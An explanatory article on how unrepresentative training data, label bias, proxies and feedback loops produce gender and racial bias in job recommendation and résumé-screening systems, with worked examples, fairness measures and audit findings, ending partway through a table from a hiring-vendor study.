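# Gender and racial bias in job recommendation systems and the role of unrepresentative training data

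## What job recommendation systems learn from and what makes that data unrepresentative

Job recommendation systems are programs that suggest vacancies to workers, rank or screen applicants for employers, or choose who sees a job advertisement. They are common. *Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2024) cites a 2021 survey of employers in the US, the UK and Germany in which 94% of respondents used some automated tool to filter or rank candidates.

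Researchers have found that a number of job recommendation systems treat women and men, or Black and white people, differently. The usual explanation is that the training data, meaning the records or text a system learns from, was unrepresentative because some groups were scarce in it or appeared mostly in stereotyped jobs. That may well be right in many cases, but checking it requires knowing what a given system learned from. Job boards, hiring tools, advertising platforms and chatbots learn from quite different data.

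### Four kinds of system

Job boards such as LinkedIn rank vacancies for each worker. They hold workers' profiles, employers' job ads and a log of what users clicked on or applied to, and this log supplies most of the training data. *A Scalable and Efficient Signal Integration System for Job Matching* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes how LinkedIn trained one of its models on 4.5 million pairs of a member and a job. Each pair was labelled 1 if the member applied for the job and 0 if not, and the model learned to predict this label. The engineers preferred applications to clicks because a click may show only passing interest.

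Tools that rank or screen applicants work for the employer. Kumar, Grosz and colleagues (2023), in *Fairness of recommender systems in the recruitment domain*, call them candidate recommenders, as opposed to job recommenders. Between August 2023 and May 2024, the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), audited firms that sell such tools. Some of the products described in its report, *AI tools in recruitment* (2024), search a database for people who fit a vacancy. Others score the skills in a CV, or predict how likely a candidate is to get through the employer's selection process. Almost all the firms had trained their tools on candidate information they already had from recruiters, and most had combined all their clients' data to build one central model that every client used. An employer who buys such a tool may therefore be using a model that learned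 mainly from other employers' applicants.

**Advertising systems.** An employer who advertises a job on Facebook picks an audience, but the platform decides who in that audience sees the ad. *Discrimination through optimization* (Ali, Korolova and colleagues, 2019) explains that whenever there is space on a user's screen, the platform runs an auction among the ads whose audience includes that user. It may combine each advertiser's bid with a score for how relevant the ad is to the user, so a lower bid sometimes wins. The relevance score is based on how users reacted to earlier ads. Meta (2026) describes the current version, a model called GEM, which learns from the content of ads and from users' engagement with them, including each user's activity history. It predicts clicks and conversions (the actions advertisers want after a click, such as sign-ups). Meta (2025) reports billions of interactions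 a day, very few of which are clicks or conversions. A click is not evidence that someone could do the job, so such a system can predict clicks and conversions very well while learning almost nothing about qualifications.

People also ask chatbots built on general language models which jobs would suit them or what salary to request, and an employer can paste in ten résumés and ask for the best three. Developers train these models in two stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next word or piece of a word in a vast amount of text, much of it from the web. It picks up grammar and facts this way, and also which names, pronouns and jobs tend to appear together. In post-training, developers train the model further, typically on example answers and on judgements about which of two answers is better. This shapes how the model responds to a question, including whether it refuses, hedges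 or favours someone. Because post-training can weaken or even reverse a pattern from the web text, a chatbot's answers alone are poor evidence of what was in its pretraining data.

These four kinds now overlap. LinkedIn's model began as Mistral-7B, a general language model, which the engineers then fine-tuned (trained further on narrower data) with the application records. Another LinkedIn system, *360Brew* (2025), takes a page of text containing the member's profile and past job interactions, followed by a question about whether the member will apply for a particular job. A skew in such a system could come from the web text, the log, or both.

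### How a system matches people to jobs

The oldest approach is matching by content. The program compares the words or coded fields in a worker's profile with those in the job ad, so a worker who lists payroll software gets payroll jobs. This works for new users, but it works less well when workers and recruiters use different words for the same thing.

Collaborative filtering avoids the wording problem by recommending what similar users chose, without using the text of the ad. If Ana and Ben both applied for jobs 1, 2 and 3, and Ben also applied for job 4, the system shows job 4 to Ana. *Job Recommender Systems* (2021), a review of the field, says an advantage of interaction data is that it can bridge the gap between the language of job seekers and that of recruiters. But the system also inherits any pattern in the earlier choices. If women with Ana's history have mostly applied for assistant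 posts, Ana will see assistant posts, even if the database doesn't record anyone's gender.

Collaborative filtering also lacks data on new workers, which engineers call the cold-start problem. Zhang and Kuhn (2025), in *Measuring Bias in Job Recommender Systems*, point out that a board has to rely on the content of the résumé at that stage. Later it can add the worker's own applications and the reactions of recruiters who looked at the résumé. Even matching by content may depend on other people's behaviour, since a board can use past applications to train the model on which résumés and ads count as similar.

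Most modern systems do the comparison with embeddings, which are lists of numbers that stand for words or documents, placed so that items used in similar ways lie close together. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but two are enough for an example. If a job ad is (0.8, 0.6) and two résumés are (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6), multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results gives 0.96 for the first résumé and 0.28 for the second, so the first ranks higher. Liu and colleagues measure similarity with this operation, called the dot product, and training moves members' embeddings closer to those of jobs they applied for. Nobody decides in advance what each number means, so if gender helps predict who applies, some of the numbers can come to encode it.

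### Four faults that people confuse

"The training data was biased" can mean several things. Kumar and colleagues trace the preference for men in Amazon's résumé tool to the company's history of hiring more men than women. That explanation is about equally consistent with a shortage of women in the records, a male-dominated occupation, or unfair decisions by past recruiters, and fixing one of these problems may not fix the others.

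Training data can contain too few examples of a group. Suppose a firm has records of interviewing 2,000 men and 20 women and hiring half of each group. The margin of error on the success rate is about 2 percentage points either way for the men and about 22 for the women. A model trained on these records would learn little about which women do well, and it may score them using patterns that hold for men.

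*Fairness and Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (Fabris, Baranowska and colleagues, 2023) describes one way that data from job platforms becomes unrepresentative. Frequent users leave more records and fuller profiles, so they dominate the training data. The ICO found that most sellers of hiring tools knew imbalances in the data could cause bias, but not all had used sampling to make their data "representative of the relevant population", and some had simply accepted the risk.

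It is tempting to assume that scarcity always hurts the scarce group. Li and colleagues give a reason to be careful. They built two résumé screeners from the records of one large US firm, where 9.4% of the applicants whom recruiters interviewed were Black or Hispanic. A standard model, which picks the applicants with the highest predicted chance of being hired, would have cut that share to 4.2%. The other model gave extra credit to applicants about whom it was uncertain, on the grounds that interviewing them would teach it something, and it raised the share to 24.3%. So the effect of thin records depended heavily on what the model did with its uncertainty. And both models selected more women than the recruiters had. (The study does not show that scarcity alone caused the drop to 4.2%.)

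A data set can be half women and still show nearly all of them in nursing and nearly all the men in engineering. Adding more people from the same labour market does not correct this skewed link between group and occupation. Fabris and colleagues distinguish horizontal segregation, where groups work in different fields, from vertical segregation, where one group holds the senior posts. Data showing either pattern can be accurate, but it becomes a problem when a developer treats the pattern as the correct answer to who belongs in which job.

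Label bias is error in the outcome that a model learns to predict. If supervisors underrate Black employees, a model that predicts supervisors' ratings will learn to underrate Black applicants, and it will look accurate when tested against more of the same ratings. Even a label that seems neutral, such as length of service, can be biased. Fabris and colleagues note that people who face harassment or discrimination at work may leave sooner, and a model trained to find long-serving staff can penalise them for it.

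Missing labels cause a related problem. Li and colleagues could see hiring outcomes only for applicants whom the firm had interviewed, so the records contain no outcomes for the rest. In job board data, a 0 can mean that a worker didn't apply for a job, but the reason is often unclear. Zhao and Wei (2026), in *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents*, list four possible reasons: the worker may never have seen the job, may not have wanted it, may have expected a rejection, or may have been unsuitable. A model that treats all four cases as a bad match can learn that women don't suit a job that the site seldom showed them.

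Recommendation systems also shape some of the data they learn from. A job board recommends a job, a worker applies because it was at the top of the list, and the board logs the application as evidence of what the worker wants. LinkedIn's *Semantic Search At LinkedIn* (2026) shows why engineers still use such records. Adding a member's recent activity, such as the last ten job titles they interacted with, made the model better at predicting clicks. The paper does not test how this affects gender gaps.

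Zhang and Kuhn created pairs of fictitious profiles, identical except for gender, on China's four largest job boards. Each profile applied for the top ten jobs on its recommended list in three rounds, two weeks apart. They scored how stereotypically female the wording of the recommended ads was, and the gap between the women's and men's lists grew from just over 0.04 standard deviations to more than 0.10. Gaps in pay, experience and other characteristics showed no clear trend. The growing gap in wording looks like modest feedback from the applications to later recommendations. However, the profiles applied for the top ten jobs whatever they were, and a real worker who ignored the stereotyped suggestions might lead the system to make fewer of them.

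### Unrepresentative of whom?

*Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems* (2022) lists what anyone who calls data unrepresentative has to specify: the target population, the characteristics that matter, and how to measure the match. People often leave these out. The table below uses invented figures for one occupation, civil engineering, and a training set in which 20% of the civil engineers are women.

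| Reference population | Women's share (invented) | How the training set compares |
|---|---|---|
| Civil engineers mentioned in web text | 10% | Has too many women |
| People working as civil engineers | 20% | Matches exactly |
| Qualified applicants for civil engineering jobs | 30% | Has too few women |
| An even split | 50% | Has far too few women |

All four verdicts are correct, and two people who disagree about whether this training set is representative may be using different rows. The right row depends on the purpose. The current workforce is probably the right comparison for forecasting next year's workforce. Qualified applicants make more sense for deciding whom to interview, although past discrimination in education may already have shrunk that pool. An even split is a goal, not a description of an existing group. That doesn't make it a bad choice, but anyone who uses it should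 state that it is a goal.

Whether ad delivery counts as biased depends on the group it is compared with. *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads* (2021) compares ads for drivers at Domino's and Instacart, two US companies with similar job requirements but very different shares of women among their drivers. A platform that showed the Domino's ad to more men would seem fair if the comparison group were Domino's workforce, but it would be steering women away for no good reason if the group were everyone qualified to drive.

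"Representative" also has a looser meaning. *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning* (2021) distinguishes data that match a population's proportions from data that let a model learn patterns that hold more generally. Data can do the second without the first. At LinkedIn, applications were 16 times rarer than skips or clicks, but Liu and colleagues deliberately departed from the site's real traffic and trained their model on equal numbers of positive and negative examples. Weighting the data back to the real ratio did not improve the model.

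A model can also learn a stereotype from data that match the workforce exactly. Suppose 300 women and 700 men, all equally qualified, applied for civil engineering jobs, and 100 of the women and 400 of the men ended up in the occupation, which gives the 20% in the table. Some of the others failed to get an offer and some went elsewhere, but the records don't distinguish between them. A model that learns to predict who becomes a civil engineer, and that can detect gender, will learn that 33% of the qualified women did so, compared with 57% of the qualified men. It will then score a man well above a woman with the same qualifications, even though every record is accurate and the share of women is correct. Collecting ten times as many records from the same labour market would only make the model's estimate of this difference more precise.

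## How skewed training data becomes a biased recommendation

### Amazon's résumé tool

The best-known case of a biased job recommendation system is a recruiting tool that Amazon built and then abandoned. Most of what the public knows about it comes from one Reuters article, *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018), which reported that Amazon had been building programs since 2014 to review résumés and find people worth recruiting. The tool gave candidates between one and five stars, and it learned from résumés that the company had received over ten years, most of them from men. Amazon's team built 500 models, each for a particular job function and location, and taught each one to recognise some 50,000 terms from past candidates' résumés.

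By 2015 Amazon had realised that its models were not rating applicants for software developer and other technical jobs in a gender-neutral way. The models marked down résumés that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two women's colleges. They gave little weight to skills that most IT applicants shared, such as programming, and favoured verbs more common on male engineers' résumés, such as "executed" and "captured". Amazon edited the programs to treat the known terms neutrally, but that didn't guarantee that the models wouldn't discriminate in other ways. It disbanded the team by the start of 2017 after executives lost hope in the project, partly because of the bias and partly because the models often recommended unqualified people, with results that seemed almost random.

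Five people described the effort to Dastin anonymously, and only one of them gave the detail about verbs. Amazon declined to comment on the technical problems. It said the tool "was never used by Amazon recruiters to evaluate candidates", but did not dispute that recruiters had looked at the tool's recommendations. The article gives no scores or selection rates for men and women, so the size of the bias is unknown. It also leaves open whether the models learned from Amazon's past hiring decisions or only from the résumés. This matters because a shortage of women in the records can be harmless or very harmful, depending on what the model learns to predict.

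### Nine hundred men and one hundred women

Suppose a firm has records of 1,000 past applicants, 900 men and 100 women, all equally qualified.

In **Case A**, few applicants were women, but the firm's decisions were fair. It hired 10% of each group, or 90 of 900 men and 10 of 100 women. A developer trains a classifier, a model that sorts records into categories, to tell the hired from the rejected. The odds of being hired (hires divided by rejections) are 90/810 = 0.111 for men and 10/90 = 0.111 for women. Logistic regression, a common type of classifier, gives gender a weight equal to the natural logarithm of the ratio of the women's odds to the men's. Here the ratio is 1, so the weight is 0 and the model learns no gender penalty, although nine in ten of the records are men's.

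**In Case B, the data has few women and the decisions are unfair.** Suppose the recruiters hired 5 women instead of 10. The women's odds fall to 5/95 = 0.053, the ratio is 0.47, and the weight is about −0.75. A résumé that would give a man a 10% chance gives a woman about 5%. This is label bias, and balancing the number of men and women doesn't remove it. If the developer used nine copies of every woman's record, half the records would be women's, but 45 hires out of 900 is still 5%, so the weight would stay at about −0.75.

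Deleting the gender column doesn't help much either. Suppose 40 of the 100 women used the word "women's" on their résumés, and the firm hired 2 of those 40 and 93 of the other 960 applicants. A classifier trained only on that word gives it a weight of −0.71, nearly the full penalty.

**Case C: few women, and a model that scores resemblance to past hires.** An employer may ask for people like its existing staff. A recommender can score each feature by dividing its share among past hires by its share among current applicants. In the fair record from case A, women were 10% of hires. If women are now 30% of applicants, being a woman gets a weight of 0.10/0.30 = 0.33 and being a man gets 0.90/0.70 = 1.29, so a man scores almost four times as high as an equally qualified woman. On the logarithmic scale of case B, that is a penalty of −1.35, the largest of the three cases, even though the records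 contain no unfair decisions.

So scarcity alone does not give a classifier a reason to mark women down, as long as it learns from fair decisions about both the hired and the rejected. Unfair decisions produce a penalty however many women the records contain. Scarcity becomes a penalty when the model rewards resemblance to past hires and the applicants have changed since. (If women were still 10% of applicants in case C, both weights would be 1.)

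The American Civil Liberties Union's *Why Amazon's Automated Hiring Tool Discriminated Against Women* gives an explanation similar to case C. It argues that a tool that favours résumés like those in its training data is "virtually guaranteed" to reproduce the existing workforce. This is consistent with the penalties Dastin reported, but so are unfair past decisions. Without knowing what the models learned to predict, nobody outside Amazon can tell which explanation is right.

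Chance also matters when a group has few records. If each of the 100 women really had a 10% chance of being hired, the firm would hire 5 or fewer about 6% of the time and 15 or more about 7% of the time, by luck alone. A classifier would turn the low result into a penalty and the high one into a bonus. Chance has a larger effect on smaller groups. If 10 of the 100 women were Black, the firm would expect to hire one of them, and changing a single decision would move that group's hiring rate to 0% or 20%. Developers often limit such swings by pulling uncertain weights towards zero, but a qualification found mainly on women's résumés may then count for too little.

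### What word embeddings absorb from text

A model that reads résumés has usually also learned associations from other text. The classic evidence comes from the word embeddings of the 2010s, which represented each word as one fixed list of numbers based on the words around it in a huge body of text.

In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) examined a popular word embedding built from Google News articles. They subtracted the numbers for "he" from those for "she" to get a direction running from male to female, then measured how far along it each occupation lay. Homemaker, nurse and receptionist were at the female end, and maestro, skipper and protege were at the male end. The researchers also used the embedding to generate 150 analogies of the form "she is to nurse as he is to surgeon", and asked ten US crowd workers to judge each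 one. In 29 of the analogies, at least five of the ten workers saw a gender stereotype.

Counting which words occur together would have missed some of this. "Male nurse" is several times more common in text than "female nurse", presumably because writers rarely mention what they take for granted. The embedding still placed "nurse" closer to the female words, because it was based on every context in which the word appeared.

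The associations also affected words that don't refer to gender. "Receptionist" was much closer to "softball" than to "football", and Bolukbasi and colleagues calculated that gender accounted for 67% of its similarity to "softball". A résumé that lists softball could therefore match a receptionist job slightly better than one that lists football, even if neither the résumés nor the job ad contain a gendered word.

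A year later, Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, published a general test for such associations. They modelled it on the Implicit Association Test, in which psychologists time how quickly people pair concepts. The association of a word w with two sets of words, A and B, is:

s(w, A, B) = average of cos(w, a) over the words a in A − average of cos(w, b) over the words b in B

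Here cos is cosine similarity, the dot product of two embeddings after scaling each to length 1. Suppose (with invented numbers) that A holds career words and B holds family words. If the name Paul has an average similarity of 0.25 to the career words and 0.15 to the family words, its score is 0.10. If Amy has 0.15 and 0.27, its score is −0.12. To compare two groups of names, the test subtracts one group's average score from the other's and divides by the standard deviation of all the scores. The result, called the effect size, can't exceed 2.

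In an embedding trained on 840 billion words of web text, men's names were closer to career words and women's names to family words, with an effect size of 1.81. White Americans' names were closer than Black Americans' names to pleasant words, with an effect size of 1.41. The same association appeared with names from a field experiment in which employers offered interviews to applicants with white-sounding names 50% more often than to otherwise identical applicants with Black-sounding names. The effect sizes for those names were 1.50 and 1.28, depending on the list of pleasant words.

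That last result is only indirect evidence about hiring, because no system in the study screened a résumé. *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases* (Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan, 2016), a first version of the paper, states the assumption that closeness to pleasant words could stand in for an invitation to interview.

The embedding also reflected the gender segregation of the labour market fairly accurately. Across 50 US occupations, the same kind of score, measuring how strongly an occupation's name was associated with female words, had a correlation of 0.90 with the share of women in that occupation in 2015.

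Training data can harm an applicant even when it describes the world accurately. For example, suppose an embedding has two numbers, the first for technical content and the second for gender, where positive means female. An ad for an engineer is (0.9, −0.3). Two résumés that differ only in the name are (0.9, −0.2) for John and (0.9, 0.2) for Mary. Their dot products with the ad are 0.87 and 0.75, so John ranks first. Bolukbasi and colleagues made the same point with a hypothetical search engine that ranks the web pages of computer science students. They also devised a way to remove the gender direction from an embedding.

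These measurements are now mostly of historical interest. Current language models recompute the numbers that represent a word for each passage it appears in, and post-training changes their answers further. An employer can't use a score from a 2016 embedding to predict how a 2026 chatbot will rank two résumés, though skewed text can still produce skewed associations.

### Proxies and compounding imbalance

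Amazon's engineers could neutralise the word "women's", but any of some 50,000 terms could be a proxy, a feature that carries information about gender without naming it. De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019) measured how much information proxies can carry in *Bias in Bios*. They collected 397,340 online biographies of people in 28 occupations and trained classifiers to predict each person's occupation from the text after the opening sentence, which stated the occupation. The label was the occupation given in the biography, so recruiters' decisions played no part.

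For each occupation, the researchers compared men's and women's true positive rates, the share of people in the occupation whom the classifier correctly placed there. The simplest classifier, which used only the words in a biography, correctly classified 71% of the male surgeons and 54.5% of the female surgeons. Women were 14.6% of the surgeons, so out of 1,000 surgeons the classifier would find about 606 of the 854 men and 80 of the 146 women. Women would then be 11.6% of the surgeons on a recruiter's list.

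De-Arteaga and colleagues call this compounding imbalance. The ratio of women to men among the people recognised equals their original ratio multiplied by the women's true positive rate divided by the men's. For surgeons, the ratio falls from 0.171 to 0.171 × 0.768 = 0.131, or about 13 women for every 100 men. The smaller group's share shrinks whenever its true positive rate is lower than the larger group's.

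The classifier also tended to miss men in mostly female jobs. Across occupations, the gap between women's and men's rates had a correlation of 0.85 with the share of women, probably because the classifier treated gender as evidence of occupation. If a biography could belong to either a surgeon or another kind of physician, "she" makes the occupation with fewer women less probable. When the researchers swapped the pronouns and titles and removed first names, 5.5% of this classifier's predictions changed, compared with 12.2% for a classifier built on word embeddings. After the swap, the simplest classifier correctly labelled some female surgeons it had previously labelled physicians, and no longer labelled some male paralegals as attorneys.

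The researchers then deleted first names, gendered pronouns and titles such as "Mrs" before training. The gaps shrank and overall accuracy stayed about the same, but the correlation between the gap and the share of women only fell from 0.85 to 0.74. A separate model could still predict a person's gender from the remaining text 68.2% of the time, on a sample where random guessing would be right half the time. The most predictive words included "women", "husband" and "mother", and the most complex occupation classifier, a neural network, gave more weight to "women" after the pronouns were removed.

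A longer list of deletions would have caught those three words but wouldn't have solved the problem, because too many words had some correlation with gender to delete them all. Some of those words may also be legitimate evidence, since men and women in the same occupation may specialise in different things, and a recruiter looking for a particular specialism needs to know who has it.

Recognising someone's current occupation is different from judging whether they would be good at a job. Many job boards also have a field for the job title, so the result matters most for software that searches free text. If that software fails to recognise a surgeon, the recruiter never sees that candidate.

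### How race enters through names

Names are a proxy for race. Besides the associations in the embedding tests, a name's rarity can affect how a model handles it. Language models break text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. A common name usually has its own token and embedding, while the model splits a rare name into several tokens.

In *Low Frequency Names Exhibit Bias and Overfitting in Contextualizing Language Models*, Wolfe and Caliskan (2021) labelled 3,757 US first names by the gender and racial group of most people who have them. They then counted how often each name appears in copies or approximations of the text used to train four early language models. The table shows each group's median count in Wikipedia and the share of its names that BERT, a Google model trained partly on Wikipedia, keeps as one token.

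| Group | Median count in Wikipedia | Kept as one token by BERT |
|---|---|---|
| White men | 28,455 | 61.9% |
| Black men | 21,857 | 56.3% |
| Asian men | 10,102 | 33.1% |
| Hispanic men | 8,384 | 32.9% |
| White women | 5,968 | 30.8% |
| Asian women | 5,660 | 21.8% |
| Hispanic women | 3,372 | 12.2% |
| Black women | 1,566 | 8.1% |

Black men's names were far more common than white women's, and Black women's names were the rarest, so rarity doesn't correspond exactly to race. The pattern also varied between models. In the paper's figures for GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, 54.1% of Black women's names were kept whole, compared with 53.5% of white men's, although its text describes white men's names as the most often kept whole in every model.

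It is much less clear whether rarity makes a model treat a name worse. With a list of 25 pleasant and 25 unpleasant words, rarer names from minority groups were further from pleasant words in BERT, with a correlation of 0.49 between frequency and pleasantness. The correlation vanished with a list of eight of each, and in GPT-2 it was near zero or slightly negative on both lists. For women's names, more exposure seemed to do harm, because BERT tied more common names more strongly to family instead of career. Adding text that mentions a group may therefore strengthen a stereotype if the new text resembles the old.

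Wolfe and Caliskan also found that the models' internal representations of rare names changed less from one sentence to another. They interpreted this as a sign of overfitting, meaning that the models relied too heavily on the few contexts in which they had seen those names. A second measurement had also supported this interpretation, but Wolfe (2022), in *Erratum to 2021.emnlp-main.41*, reported a programming error in that measurement, and its link to name frequency disappeared after the correction.

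Rare names are more often split into several tokens, so the effects of race and tokenisation are easy to confuse. An and Rudinger (2023), in *Nichelle and Nancy*, separated the two by grouping 686 names by race, gender and number of tokens. They put the names into multiple-choice questions about social situations, where the name should make no difference, and recorded which wrong answers a version of BERT chose. With the name Nichelle, it chose 183 of the 5,457 wrong answers containing the word "violent". They compiled such error rates into a profile for each name and tested whether the profile predicted the name's group.

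An and Rudinger found that names' profiles distinguished most pairs of groups almost perfectly. Black and white women's names had different profiles even when every name was a single token, and within a group, profiles also varied with the number of tokens in a name. Splitting names into tokens more evenly would therefore not have removed the effect of race. The results were weaker in two other models, and different profiles don't necessarily mean worse treatment. An and Rudinger also balanced the names in the question set used for fine-tuning, but this helped little. They concluded that the associations came mainly from pretraining, which researchers can check more directly when they can inspect a model's training text.

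### How clicks and hires feed back into training

Because a job recommendation system shapes some of the records it later learns from, a small skew may not stay small.

If each round of recruiting considered only the people whom the surgeon classifier recognised in the round before, and its recognition rates for women and men stayed the same, women's share would drop from 14.6% to 4.4% in five rounds. De-Arteaga and colleagues ran a more careful simulation with their neural network. They let the gap between the two rates change with the share of women, and the imbalance also grew with each round. These calculations demonstrate the arithmetic but aren't forecasts, because real applicants don't pass through the same classifier ten times and new people enter the occupation.

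The résumé scorer in case C, by contrast, can preserve an imbalance or make it much worse, depending on how the employer uses its scores. With 30% women among the applicants and weights of 0.33 and 1.29, selecting people in proportion to their scores gives 0.30 × 0.33 = 10% women, the same share as among past hires. Retraining on the new hires leaves the share at 10%, however many women apply. But employers usually interview from the top of a ranked list. If the candidates are otherwise equal, every man ranks above every woman, so the firm hires no women and the next model has no female hires to learn from.

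*Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (2025), a review, points out that users' responses to the jobs a system shows them can also end up in the test data. A job board that tests a new model on clicks from the old model's recommendations will tend to prefer a new model that agrees with the old one. *Recommending Dream Jobs in a Biased Real World* (2019) notes that when a sample leaves some cases out, adding more records of the same kind doesn't help. *Fairness in AI* (2024) raises the possibility that women whom a system keeps rejecting will stop applying for certain jobs. Their absence would then look like a lack of interest.

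Most of the evidence that such loops amplify bias comes from simulations and from fields other than recruitment. *Feedback Loop and Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems* (2020) simulated users interacting with recommendations over repeated rounds. The system's existing bias towards popular items grew, and grew more for women, who were the smaller group and had supplied fewer ratings. Zhang and Kuhn's audit of job boards in China comes closest to measuring feedback on real job boards, and it suggested that the feedback is modest.

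Feedback can also correct a bias. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (2023) simulated a content recommender that began with unrepresentative data. Retraining made the data more representative of one group after very few steps, but of the other only much later. A developer who tracks only accuracy can miss this sort of difference. *Data Feedback Loops* (2022) found that retraining classifiers on later data made them more accurate and more biased at the same time.

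## Choosing a measure of bias and applying it to real hiring records

Investigators need a way to measure bias before they can ask whether training data caused it. Several measures are common, and the same system can pass one and fail another.

### Five measures

The simplest approach is to compare how often a tool picks people from each group. A group's selection rate is the number of people selected divided by the number who applied, and its impact ratio is:

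impact ratio = group's selection rate / selection rate of the most-selected group

If a tool recommends 30 of 100 women and 50 of 100 men, the women's impact ratio is 0.30/0.50 = 0.60. US regulators often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of adverse impact, a threshold known as the four-fifths rule. The ratio suits screening tools that give a clear yes or no, and calculating it requires no information about who was qualified.

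Demographic parity is the requirement that selection rates be equal:

P(selected | woman) = P(selected | man)

It makes most sense when there is no good reason to expect the groups to differ, or when the available evidence of merit is itself suspect. Kumar and colleagues list it among the definitions that researchers use for recruitment systems, along with equal opportunity, which compares only the qualified people in each group:

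P(selected | qualified woman) = P(selected | qualified man)

These two probabilities are true positive rates, and the classifier that missed a larger share of female surgeons than male surgeons failed this test. Equal opportunity is a suitable measure when there is a trustworthy record of who is qualified.

Job boards and candidate searches usually produce a ranked list instead of a yes or no, and people pay most attention to the top. A common way to measure exposure gives the item in position k a weight of 1/log₂(k + 1), which is 1 for first place, 0.63 for second and 0.5 for third. Suppose a recruiter's page lists three men followed by three women. All six are on the page, so the selection rates are equal, but the men's average exposure is 0.71 and the women's is 0.39. The weights are an assumption about how quickly attention falls, and are worth checking against what users click.

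Counterfactual difference is the change in a score when only the sign of gender or race changes:

d = score(profile, woman) − score(profile, man)

Paired audits average this over many profiles. They provide the most direct evidence that a tool reacts to gender or race, but they need someone who can run the tool on invented profiles. They can also miss proxies, since changing the name on a résumé doesn't change the college or the career break. Scores may also vary when the profile stays the same. Privacy International's *Humanless Resources?*, a July 2026 investigation of two recruitment platforms, found that the same algorithm gave identical CVs different scores on different attempts. An auditor therefore has to submit the same profile several times to measure this variation before attributing a difference in scores to the name.

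### Why the measures conflict

Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and 60 of the men and 30 of the women are qualified. A tool that selects exactly those 90 people satisfies equal opportunity, because it selects every qualified person in both groups. If it uses only qualifications, its counterfactual difference is also zero. But it selects 60% of the men and 30% of the women, so the women's impact ratio is 0.50.

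The tool could satisfy both demographic parity and equal opportunity by selecting 50 of the qualified men, 25 of the qualified women and 25 unqualified women. It would then select half of each group and five-sixths of the qualified people in each. However, it would also select 25 of the 70 unqualified women and none of the 40 unqualified men.

The general relationship is:

selection rate = q × TPR + (1 − q) × FPR

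Here q is the share of the group that is qualified, TPR (the true positive rate) is the share of qualified people whom the tool selects, and FPR (the false positive rate) is the share of unqualified people whom it selects. If two groups have the same TPR and FPR but a different q, their selection rates must differ, unless the tool selects qualified and unqualified people at the same rate. Better training data can't remove this conflict between equal error rates and equal selection rates, because it follows from how the rates are defined.

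Employers seldom know which applicants are really qualified. Their records usually show whom they hired, and a test based on those records may count the people hired as the qualified ones. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women are really qualified, and past recruiters hired 40 of those men, 20 of those women and nobody else. A tool that copies the recruiters exactly will select 100% of the "qualified" people in both groups and pass the equal opportunity test, even though it selects only 80% of the men and 40% of the women who are really qualified. The test can't detect the problem because it relies on the same biased labels as the model. Comparing selection rates would detect it, since the tool selects 40% of all the men and 20% of all the women, an impact ratio of 0.50.

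Later job performance would be a better standard, but employers see it only for the people they hire. *Measuring disparate impact in human and machine decisions* develops a measure that adjusts for such differences between people, but the measure has the same limitation. It requires an outcome to adjust for, which analysts may not have or may not agree on.

### How pooling jobs can mislead

Even a simple selection rate can give the wrong direction of bias if it combines different jobs. In this invented example, two groups apply for two jobs.

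| | Group A selected | Group B selected | B's rate divided by A's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job 1 | 80 of 100 (80%) | 240 of 400 (60%) | 0.75 |
| Job 2 | 80 of 400 (20%) | 15 of 100 (15%) | 0.75 |
| Both jobs together | 160 of 500 (32%) | 255 of 500 (51%) | 1.59 |

Group B does worse in both jobs, with a ratio under 0.8 in each. When the jobs are pooled, B seems to do much better and A appears to suffer adverse impact, with a ratio of 0.63. This happens because most of B applied for the job where most applicants are accepted, while most of A applied for the one that is harder to get.

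Pooling records from different jobs can also create the appearance of bias where there is none. If job 1 selected 60% of applicants from both groups and job 2 selected 20%, neither job would favor a group. But if 80% of group A applied to job 2, 80% of group B applied to job 1, and the rest applied to the other job, the pooled selection rates would be 28% for A and 52% for B.

A ratio also needs a check against chance. The usual one is a z-test:

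z = (s_A − s_B) / √[p(1 − p)(1/n_A + 1/n_B)]

Here s_A and s_B are the two selection rates, n_A and n_B are the numbers of applicants, and p is the selection rate for both groups combined. A z of 1.96 or more means a gap this large would arise less than about 5% of the time if the true rates were equal. The z is 3.7 for job 1 and 1.1 for job 2, so although their ratios are identical, only job 1 has enough evidence to rule out luck with much confidence.

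### Four million applications screened by one vendor

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) found the same pooling problem in real records. Its data comes from pymetrics, a company that screens applicants with online games. The data covers about 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022.

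Applicants play 12 or 16 games designed to measure traits such as processing speed and willingness to take risks. A model turns the results into a score between 0 and 1, and the study counts anything above 0.5 as a recommendation. The models do not receive names, résumés, race or gender. On average they recommend 58.2% of the applicants for a position, and the employer will probably reject the rest without human review.

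The pooled figures looked acceptable. The models recommended 58.3% of white, 56.8% of Hispanic, 53.3% of Asian and 52.5% of Black applicants, so the Black rate was 0.90 times the white rate. Researchers at pymetrics had published their own pooled analysis, which also found no gaps large enough to prompt scrutiny under US rules.

Bommasani and colleagues then tested each position separately. Among positions where at least 30 applicants had stated their race, they counted adverse impact only where the ratio was below 0.8 and the gap was statistically significant. Testing hundreds of positions produces some false alarms by chance, so they applied a correction that limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged positions to 5%.

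| Group | Positions tested | Positions with adverse impact | Share of the group's applications that went to them | Extra recommendations if rates had been equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 772 | 82 (10.6%) | 25.87% | 11,513 |
| Asian | 883 | 47 (5.3%) | 14.74% | 29,320 |
| Hispanic | 748 | 6 (0.8%) | 1.56% | 647 |
| White | 877 | 4 (0.5%) | 0.82% | 1,519 |

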